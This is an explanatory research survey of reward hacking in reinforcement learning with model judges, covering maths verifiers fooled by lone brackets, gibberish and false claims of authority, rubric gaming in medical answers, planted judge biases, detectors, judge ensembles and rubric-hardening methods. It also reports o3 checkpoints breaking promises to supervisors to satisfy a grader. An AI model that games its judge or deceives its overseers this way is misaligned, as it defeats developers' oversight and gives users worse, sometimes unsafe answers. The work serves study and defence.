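A program that compares answers by fixed rules doesn't accept a blank space as correct, but it rejects many correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three such programs on maths. Nearly every answer the programs accepted was right, but they rejected about 14% of the correct ones, such as 45° when the reference answer was π/4. They rejected a larger share when a stronger model wrote the answers.

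The team therefore sent the answers that the rules rejected to a small reasoning judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with this combination averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for one trained with the rules alone.

Next, they fine-tuned the judge on its own reasoning, keeping only the cases where its verdict agreed with GPT-4o's. On a fixed test, the judge then recovered 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. But after about 450 training steps, the policy learned to fool it with a single symbol or a long string of random characters. The training reward jumped while GPT-4o's score for the same policy fell steeply. The best checkpoint averaged only 55.6%. On a second maths dataset, the policy ended up at 55.5%, against 58.7% for one trained with the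 rules alone.

The judge's reasoning did not prevent this. In one case the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy had written only an opening curly bracket. The judge filled in the missing part, reasoning that the answer was a set containing 0.3, that such a set is equivalent to the number, and that the answer was therefore correct.

Fine-tuning may not be the whole cause. The fine-tuned judge's prompt included the question, while the original judge's prompt left it out and included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that such a difference matters a great deal. Their 72-billion-parameter judge accepted 66.8% of empty answers, but the same model accepted only 1.2% of the deceptive answers in Huang and colleagues' tests, which used the prompt without the question. The two teams also used different answers and problems, but a judge's weaknesses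 depend on its prompt as well as on the model.

### Long reasoning and immediate verdicts

Huang and colleagues also tested judges on 13 kinds of deceptive answer, including stray symbols, gibberish, false claims of authority and planted verdicts. Their results can be used for a rough comparison of models that reason at length with chat models that usually reason more briefly. DeepSeek built its two smaller reasoning models from Qwen2.5-Math and the two larger ones from ordinary Qwen2.5, so the table pairs each with a chat model from the same family. It shows the average percentage of deceptive answers accepted.

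| Size | Chat model from the same family | Model that reasons at length |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 23.7 | 12.3 |
| 7 billion | 22.8 | 8.6 |
| 14 billion | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 32 billion | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The long-reasoning model did better at every size, although the paired models also differ in the rest of their training.

The most robust judges didn't reason before giving a verdict. Other researchers had trained xVerify to judge directly whether an answer matches the reference answer. The version with half a billion parameters accepted 0.1% of the deceptive answers, and the version with 3 billion accepted 0.4%. Huang and colleagues trained a policy with the larger version, again using it to recheck answers that the rules had rejected. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's verdicts at every reported checkpoint up to step 550.

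They give two reasons for this. First, a judge that reasons writes intermediate text, which a misleading answer can steer. Second, training to sort answers into right and wrong may teach a judge to ignore surface features. The second reason fits the wider evidence better, because Zhao and colleagues' 70- and 72-billion-parameter chat models also gave immediate verdicts but accepted most of the empty answers. The judges that resisted best in both studies were trained specifically to give immediate verdicts.

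The original DeepSeek judge accepted 12.3% of the deceptive answers, but the policy didn't exploit this weakness during training. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy wasn't strong enough to find the judge's flaws.

### How often a flaw pays

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a more precise account. A policy gets rewarded for a deceptive pattern only when it produces the pattern and the judge accepts it. They call the expected number of such rewards in each training step the pattern's exposure:

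exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for the pattern

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. If 2% of them contain only a stray symbol and the judge accepts those 60% of the time, it rewards 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1, per step on average. If 0.5% contain only an unsupported claim to be correct and the judge accepts those 90% of the time, it rewards about 1.2. Training therefore rewards the first pattern more than twice as often, even though the second would look worse in a test of the judge alone. Each reward makes a pattern more common, so the first should take over sooner.

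To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO for 300 steps against seven judges, on maths problems with whole-number answers. They studied 14 patterns, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. On its own, the policy produced a pattern in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, so the team planted the patterns by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by deceptive ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the team rotated these shares so that every pattern appeared at each level.

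Before reinforcement learning, they measured how often the policy produced each pattern and how often each judge accepted it. They then tracked the share of test answers that showed the pattern and were wrong, but that the judge accepted. They counted a pattern as exploited once this share had risen by at least five percentage points in two checks in a row.

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the judge's false-positive rate on a pattern multiplied by the rate at which the policy produces it. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of these runs and the highest production rate in 2. In 5 runs, it had neither.

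The false-positive rate was nearly as good as exposure at a different task, telling patterns that the policy exploited in some run from those it didn't. In random pairs with one pattern of each kind, drawn from the runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked the exploited pattern higher 97% of the time, the false-positive rate 94%, and static accuracy only 38%, which is worse than guessing. Testing the judge alone therefore gives a good idea of which flaws a policy will exploit, but a much poorer idea of which it will exploit first.

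Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. The starting step was roughly 280 divided by the exposure, or about step 90 for an exposure of 3.1. In the main runs, the policy never began to exploit a pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

Six further runs tested predictions that the team had recorded in advance. Each run had only two planted patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure gave a different prediction from one of the two separate rates about which pattern the policy would exploit first. In one run, the policy falsely claimed authority in 2.1% of its answers, and the judge accepted this 61% of the time. The policy made unsupported claims to be correct in 0.6% of its answers, and the judge accepted those 90% of the time. The policy exploited false authority first, at step 60. Exposure predicted the right pattern in all six runs. The team had trained only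 policies for which the higher exposure was at least 1.3 times the lower, so these runs don't test cases where the two are closer.

Once most answers in a group follow the first pattern, nearly every answer has the same chance of acceptance, and a pattern that the judge accepts more often can start to replace it. In three of the six runs, the second pattern had replaced the first by step 300. A judge's false-positive rates therefore matter more later in training, as long as the policy still occasionally produces the pattern that the judge accepts more often.

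Exposure also helps explain Huang and colleagues' puzzle. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against the original DeepSeek judge and a fine-tuned version of it. The fine-tuned judge had higher static accuracy (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a lone curly bracket as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs. They exploited the original in one run, the only one where its highest exposure passed 1.92. The two judges' prompts differed in the same way as in Huang and colleagues' experiment, so fine-tuning may again not be the only cause of the weakness.

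### Why only on hard problems

Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. No exploitation occurred on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even at exposures as high as 9.4. The judges accepted about 15% of the deceptive answers in both sets, so they were no easier to fool on the hard problems.

The difference lies in GRPO's advantages. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, the advantage of each accepted answer is

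√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Early in training, the judges that were easy to fool accepted about 21% of all answers on hard problems and 64% on easy ones. The formula gives 1.81 for hard problems and 0.70 for easy ones, so a successful trick counts about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one.

A failed trick also costs more on an easy problem, because most of the other answers in the group pass. A rejected answer gets an advantage of −√(7q / (8(1 − q))), which is −0.48 on hard problems and −1.25 on easy ones. A trick that works 60% of the time then has these average advantages:

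hard: 0.6 × 1.81 − 0.4 × 0.48 = +0.89

easy: 0.6 × 0.70 − 0.4 × 1.25 = −0.08

On easy problems, the policy does slightly better by answering normally, so training discourages the trick. In general, training reinforces a trick only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average answer. When Lyu and colleagues added this condition to their score, the score separated exploited from unexploited patterns 99% of the time. The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

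### Does robustness follow reasoning?

The seven judges reach their verdicts in different ways. The table gives their static accuracy (%) on the policy's own answers and examples of what they accepted. General-Verifier's false-positive figure comes from Huang and colleagues' tests.

| Judge | Before the verdict | Static accuracy | Deceptive answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Reasons at length | 93.3 | Lone bracket, 13% |
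| The same model, fine-tuned | Reasons at length | 97.9 | Lone bracket, 63% |
| General-Verifier, 1.5 billion | Reasons | 98.8 | Unsupported claim, 29% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | May explain first | 96.7 | Unsupported claim, 90% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | May explain first | 98.7 | Lone bracket, 69% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | May explain first, thinking mode off | Not measured | Lone bracket, 85% |
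| xVerify, 0.5 billion | Nothing | 98.5 | No pattern above 0.4% |

Judges that reasoned were not consistently more robust here. The two DeepSeek judges both reason at length, but one accepted a lone bracket almost five times as often as the other. The smallest judge was the only one that gave its verdict immediately, and no policy exploited it. Size offered little protection either. Qwen3.6 accepted almost nothing except the bracket, but a policy can exploit that single flaw if it outputs a lone bracket. The newer Qwen3.8, also with its thinking mode off, accepted no pattern on more than 1.5% of problems, so the team did not train a policy against it.

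These results do not isolate the effect of reasoning, because no judge appears in the table both with and without it. xVerify is also a specialist that checks whether two answers match. Its success shows that a judge can do this job safely without reasoning, but it is little evidence about judging essays, which have no reference answer to match.

### What exposure can't predict

The experiment used one small policy and short training runs, and the 12 runs with exploitation began from only three starting policies. Planting the patterns made it possible to test their effect but also guaranteed that the policy would find them. Without planting, total exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted every pattern, and three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation.

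Policies in the other two studies found such tricks by themselves. Batch size may be part of the reason. Huang and colleagues' policy wrote 8,192 answers per step, 32 times as many as Lyu and colleagues', so an equally rare pattern would have been rewarded 32 times as often per step. Huang and colleagues' policy was also larger and started from a different model.

A developer can calculate exposure only for patterns already on a list. The invented rules and self-praise that fooled Liu and colleagues' gold judge are not among the 14 patterns, and they appeared after hundreds of training steps. Such a strategy may have almost no exposure at the start and become common only after training has rewarded simpler versions of it.

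A more capable model may also reason about what will score well, so chance exposure may not fully explain which flaws it finds. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To measure this, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

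They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training across 14 coding tests, though by different amounts. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two of the saved versions wrote about the grader in 30–32% of their transcripts.

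The study didn't examine whether such a model finds a judge's flaws sooner. But if a policy can guess what a judge will accept, it may produce a trick often from the first attempt. The rate at which it produced that trick before training would then underestimate the risk.

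## Do rubrics stop a policy from gaming the judge?

A judge that gives one overall score can reward almost anything in an answer, including an invented rule or self-praise. A rubric limits this by making the judge check specific criteria. But a policy can still exploit mistakes in how the judge applies the criteria, as well as anything the rubric leaves out.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI turned rubrics from an evaluation tool into a reward for reinforcement learning. For each prompt, a language model reads a reference answer and writes a list of criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge then marks every criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

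reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

In a looser version, which did best, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. The team used this version to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. On other HealthBench prompts, this policy scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for a policy trained on direct scores and 31.7% for one whose judge saw a reference answer instead of a rubric. HealthBench marks answers with rubrics, so it may favour policies trained on them. But in a separate experiment, training with rubrics raised accuracy on a multiple-choice science test by up to 7% relative to direct scoring.

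### Full marks for a worse answer

One of the paper's rubrics shows how a list of criteria can fall short. The user asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The table shows how two invented answers score under the team's training weights.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
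| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only part of the deficit at first | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses the patient's figures accurately | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Interprets the base deficit, a measure of acidity | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

Answer A earns 5.0 / 5.3, or 0.94, and answer B earns 1.00. Suppose B also tells the doctor not to monitor the patient's potassium. Bicarbonate can lower potassium to a dangerous level, so B is the worse answer, but no criterion mentions potassium. Training still makes B's advice more likely, even though the judge has marked every criterion correctly.

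### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, separated mistakes by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained a Qwen2.5-7B policy with GRPO on medical prompts and on science prompts, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). Liu and colleagues at Meta had used gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, as their gold judge.

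A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Before training, GPT-4o-mini gave credit that most of the panel refused in 10.3% of its medical judgements and 19.8% of its science ones. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 4.8% and 5.5%. Both judges wrongly gave credit more often than they wrongly refused it, and the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) concludes that this is the main way rubric judges fail in general.

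To see what the policy was learning, the team looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise on medical prompts. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% on medical prompts and between 19% and 28% on science prompts, with no upward trend.

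HealthBench scores, graded by another model, followed a similar pattern. Under the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. Under the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450.

However, the panel isn't clearly a better marker than the strong judge. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had marked, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did, while GPT-4o-mini did worse. Some of the credits the panel rejected may therefore have been correct, especially in the strong judge's runs.

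Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit into three types. In 36%, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied or didn't fully support, such as a recommendation without the required reason. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

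Each judge here marked a whole rubric in one go, which probably wasn't the main cause of the errors, even though Liao and colleagues found that long lists can make judges lenient. When this study's team had models mark the expert-graded medical answers one criterion at a time, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points, although those answers came with different rubrics.

The panel is expensive to run, so the team also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how likely the same policy was to write those answers without the rubric:

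gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it

The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with the rubric in its prompt. Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's score kept rising until the end of training or very close to it, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. Putting the rubric in the prompt also showed how little of it the policy had learned from training. The untrained model scored 75% with the panel when given the medical rubric, while the policy trained against the weak judge never scored above 38% without it.

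### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

When a panel of three models used the rubric to compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the untrained model's, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7.

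| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The policy's answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and they contained more false claims. The rubrics encouraged this because about 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and under 9% went to correctness or things to avoid. During training, the share of "contain this" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Criteria asking for safety disclaimers had the largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

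Listing every way an answer could go wrong is much harder than listing what a good answer should mention, so adding a few warnings to the rubric may not stop a policy from gaming the judge. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing their pitfall criteria left the policy's score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggested that it is hard for a model writing a rubric to predict which mistakes the policy will make.

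The preference for the untrained model may be somewhat exaggerated. Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges without rubrics to rate conciseness, to pay special attention to false claims, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer. No people compared the answers. The preference was also weaker on HealthBench's own prompts. Among those where the panel had a clear favourite both with and without the rubric, the panel chose the untrained model on 57% when judging without the rubric, compared with 82% in the main test.

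*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same split in medical consultations. When two judges from different model families compared answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all of them. The trained policy wrote four times as much. But the judges disagreed about science answers, and both preferred the trained policy in dialogue and writing. Rubrics therefore don't always make answers worse overall. Medicine may be a bad case because a longer answer has more chances to include something false.

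More reasoning could help a judge apply the listed criteria correctly, for example by noticing that an answer gives two symptoms where the criterion asks for three. But if the reward counts only those criteria, the judge can't take marks off for bad advice about potassium that none of them covers. Even the three panel models, all stronger than the judges that developers usually train with, favoured the worse medical answers when they applied the rubric.

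The study doesn't show how much reasoning helps with the first kind. The strong judge was a reasoning model and the weak one wasn't, but they differ in many other ways, and both were prompted to write a short explanation before each verdict. Rubrics aren't a substitute for a good judge, since policies still hacked the non-reasoning judge that Liu and colleagues supplied with rubrics.

### Planting a bias in the judge

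A judge's biases are usually hidden and mixed together, which makes it hard to say when a policy starts exploiting one. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by adding a known bias to the reward. In their test bed, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against the rubric and a second looks for a particular feature:

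reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The four features were particular words, kind closing phrases, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. The team trained a Qwen3-4B policy with each bias on the HealthBench dataset and on VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions. They considered exploitation to have started once the reward had diverged from the rubric score and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers.

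The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. It never adopted kind closings on VerInstruct or the three-part format on HealthBench, probably because it rarely produced them there. That fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a flaw matters only if the policy comes across it.

| Planted bias | Dataset | Exploitation began (step) | Odds ratio | Detector's estimate (step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
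| Kind closings | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 | 75 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 | 86 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 | 132 |
| Three-part format | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 | 383 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 | 454 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 | 482 |

The odds ratio compares how common a feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 0.53 for self-praise means that the odds of finding it in a good answer were about half the odds of finding it in a bad one. Within each dataset, the lower the ratio, the later exploitation began. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature that often accompanies good answers spreads along with them, while one that accompanies bad answers is held back by their low scores. This pattern is plausible but not established, since each dataset had only three runs.

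How quickly a trick spread after that depended on how easily the policy could perform it. When asked directly, the policy produced the words, closings and self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the three-part format only 66% of the time. The format spread much more slowly than the other features, and changing the size of the bonus hardly affected how fast it spread.

Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. On HealthBench, the policy trained with that bias scored 36.1%, while one trained without any planted bias scored 47.4%. On a test of instruction following, the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 23.7%, while the one without a planted bias scored 33.3%. But on Arena-Hard, the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored higher than the unbiased one, 10.5% to 8.5%, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have missed the problem.

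Judges can reward self-praise even when no one has deliberately introduced that bias. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a rubric judge could give high scores to answers that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. After 600 steps of one run, all eight answers received full rubric marks in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric score gave no training signal in those groups.

CHERRL can also be used to test detectors, because the step at which exploitation starts is known. The team built an agent that compares answers from early and late in training, guesses how the policy is exploiting the judge, and searches for the step where this began. The agent could see the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not how much of the reward came from the bias. It found the exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average. Claude Code, a general-purpose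 coding agent, also found it in all six, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps depending on the underlying model. A simpler monitor that read the policy's reasoning at fixed intervals missed it in three.

All six of those runs contained a trick to find, so the comparison can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one bias, with a large, fixed bonus. Real biases are likely to be weaker and to overlap.

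### Leaving out criteria at random

Many criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across prompts, so a policy can meet them each time with the same template. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such templates less reliable by leaving a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at each training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly, and the judge's workload doesn't change.

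Dropout may disturb narrow advantages more than broad ones. Suppose one answer beats its group's average by one point on each of ten criteria, and another beats it by ten points on a single heavily weighted criterion. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average five points. But the first answer's lead typically varies by about 1.6 points around that average, while the second's is ten points half the time and zero the other half. The team offers this as intuition and doesn't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

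They trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored answers on two other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The table gives the average gold score in percent over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and subject | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
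| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains were 3.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the largest policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. The peaks hardly differed, so a developer who could use the gold judge to stop training at the peak would gain little from dropout. Leaving out 60% of the criteria made the medical policy slightly worse than using them all.

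The medical gains are also uncertain. A second run of one setting, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout, scored 23.1%, no better than the run without dropout. The science gains are larger and appear at every size, so they are less likely to be due to chance.

Dropping one criterion does little if another requires nearly the same thing. In a medical rubric about a childhood elbow injury, four criteria require an anatomical explanation, and one of these requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". If each has a 50% chance of being dropped, the chance of dropping all four is only 1 in 16. Block Dropout raises this to about 1 in 2 by grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit. Its gold score was 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout's, but the 2.8 came from the repeated medical setting, where ordinary dropout had done better in the earlier pair of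 runs.

The gold judge in these experiments also scores answers against a rubric. The results are therefore evidence about gaming the training judge, but they can't show whether people would prefer the answers overall.

### Attacking the rubric before training

A different team, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), try to fill the gaps in advance. Their method, RubricArmor, which they describe in *Rubric Armor*, works in rounds:

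1. An attacker model writes an answer meant to pass every criterion but fail the task, and names the defect.
2. The judge marks the answer. If it gets full marks, a second judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the defect is real and serious.
3. Another model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The revision stands only if the answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the change.

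The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until RubricArmor adds a check for that error. An attacker might find the missing potassium criterion in the same way.

On nine sets of paired answers, RubricArmor's rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers. The rubrics barely grew, so the improvement came from better criteria, not longer lists.

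Training with these rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, across three policies and five measures. For example, it raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.9% to 33.6%. The best competing method reached 32.4%.

This is only indirect evidence that RubricArmor prevents gaming. The judge on these benchmarks was GPT-4.1, which Liu and colleagues' policies had fooled. Training also lasted only about 47 updates (three passes through 2,000 prompts in batches of 128), fewer than a policy needed to start exploiting any of CHERRL's planted biases.

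The method needs many model calls for each prompt, and a mistake by the second judge can end up in the rubric. It also looks for answers that substantially fail the task, so it may miss padding, which caused the biggest drop in Mahmoud and colleagues' ratings. *MetaRubric* (2026) instead revises and reweights the criteria during training, using the errors the policy makes.

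## What else makes a judge harder to game, and what does it cost?

Developers can also keep the rubric and change how many judges score an answer, what information the judges get, what they learn from, or when training stops. Most tests of these defences used judges that don't reason, so we can't be sure how well the results apply to reasoning judges.

### Several judges at once

If judges make different mistakes, a trick that fools one may fail with the others, and averaging their scores reduces the reward for that trick. Afrin and Shihab (2026) review early experiments on this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. In those experiments, by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles of reward models often reduced over-optimisation but didn't end it. The ensembles worked best when their members already differed before being trained as reward models. Averaging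 didn't remove mistakes that all the members made.

A short formula shows why. If each of J judges has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With ρ = 0.5, four judges are equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones and ten are equivalent to 1.8. Adding more judges never raises this above two.

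Comparing judges with one another doesn't reveal the errors they share. If every judge overrates confident answers by one point, their scores are the same as if the judges were unbiased and confident answers really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that only outside evidence of quality can distinguish the two cases. A single gold judge is imperfect evidence, because its own errors look just like an error shared by all the other judges.

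Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, encountered shared errors during training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on grade-school maths, using the policy itself as the judge. The reward was the log-probability that the judge, without reasoning first, would reply "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a policy trained on the true answers. In longer runs, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the policy padded its work with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Adding three frozen judges from other model families and averaging the four rewards smoothed the reward curve, but accuracy still collapsed.

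Different judges can also reject the same correct answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, strict judges often rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Models trained against these judges learned to reply "I don't know" to most such questions, including ones they had reliably answered before. Training against a majority vote of five judges had the same effect, and the models refused to answer 85–95% of the former-state questions they had previously got right. On one set of questions, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76–88% of the time.

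Disagreement between judges can still be useful. When two judges differ widely on an answer, RaRE, a method from *Judging the Judges* (a different paper from the formatting study of the same name), ignores that answer by giving it its group's average reward, so its advantage is zero. RaRE can also give more weight to the judge whose probabilities are less spread out. The table shows HealthBench scores, in percent, for a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with medical rubrics.

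| Reward | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 33.9 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disputed answers ignored | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disputed answers ignored | 36.4 |

Plain averaging was worse than using the better judge alone, and the gains came from ignoring disputed answers. But the results varied widely with the cut-off. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, ignoring the most disputed 5% of answers raised the Gemini and DeepSeek score from 31.4% to 33.0%, while ignoring only 2% lowered it to 27.3%. Leaving out so few answers seems unlikely to do that much harm, so some of these differences probably reflect variation between training runs. On science questions with known answers, the best ensemble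 scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, which is not a significant difference over five runs.

The judges in these runs used little or no reasoning. Weighting by confidence would probably add little with reasoning judges, because they usually give one score a probability near 1. Ignoring answers on which the judges disagree could still work, but it wouldn't stop tricks that fool every judge. It can also discard an answer in which only one judge detected something dangerous.

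Running several judges multiplies the compute needed. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less, either because several scoring heads share one network or because the weights of several reward models are averaged into one. The members of these ensembles have more in common, so they probably share more errors.

### Several verdicts from one judge

A reasoning judge can assess the same answer several times and take the majority verdict or the average score. This corrects occasional mistakes but makes frequent ones more frequent. If a trick fools the judge in 30% of independent assessments, it fools a majority of five only 16% of the time. If it works in 70% of assessments, it fools the majority 84% of the time. Voting may therefore protect least against tricks that usually work, which are the ones that training reinforces most.

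The best evidence from training is the *RRC* experiment, where taking the majority verdict of eight runs added about two points to the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score. The experiment used reasoning judges, but another language model scored the benchmark. Raychev and colleagues found that voting over 5 or 16 reasoning samples made their judges modestly more accurate on the fixed test. To save computation during training, they used only one sample for each order of the stories, so nobody knows whether voting would have narrowed the gap between their reasoning and non-reasoning judges.

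### Training on the judge's mistakes

Zhao and colleagues made a judge reject empty answers by adding examples of them to its training data, which requires knowing about the flaw already. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for a judge's flaws automatically. Their method, REFORM, goes like this:

1. A model trained to write good answers proposes several likely next tokens.
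2. The search picks the token that gives the answer so far the lowest score from the judge, with an adjustment to keep the text fluent.
3. If the judge scores the finished answer below a known bad answer to the same prompt, the new answer counts as a failure.
4. A model trained to write bad answers runs the same search in reverse, looking for bad answers that the judge scores too highly.
5. The failures go into the training data with the right labels, and the judge trains again from scratch.

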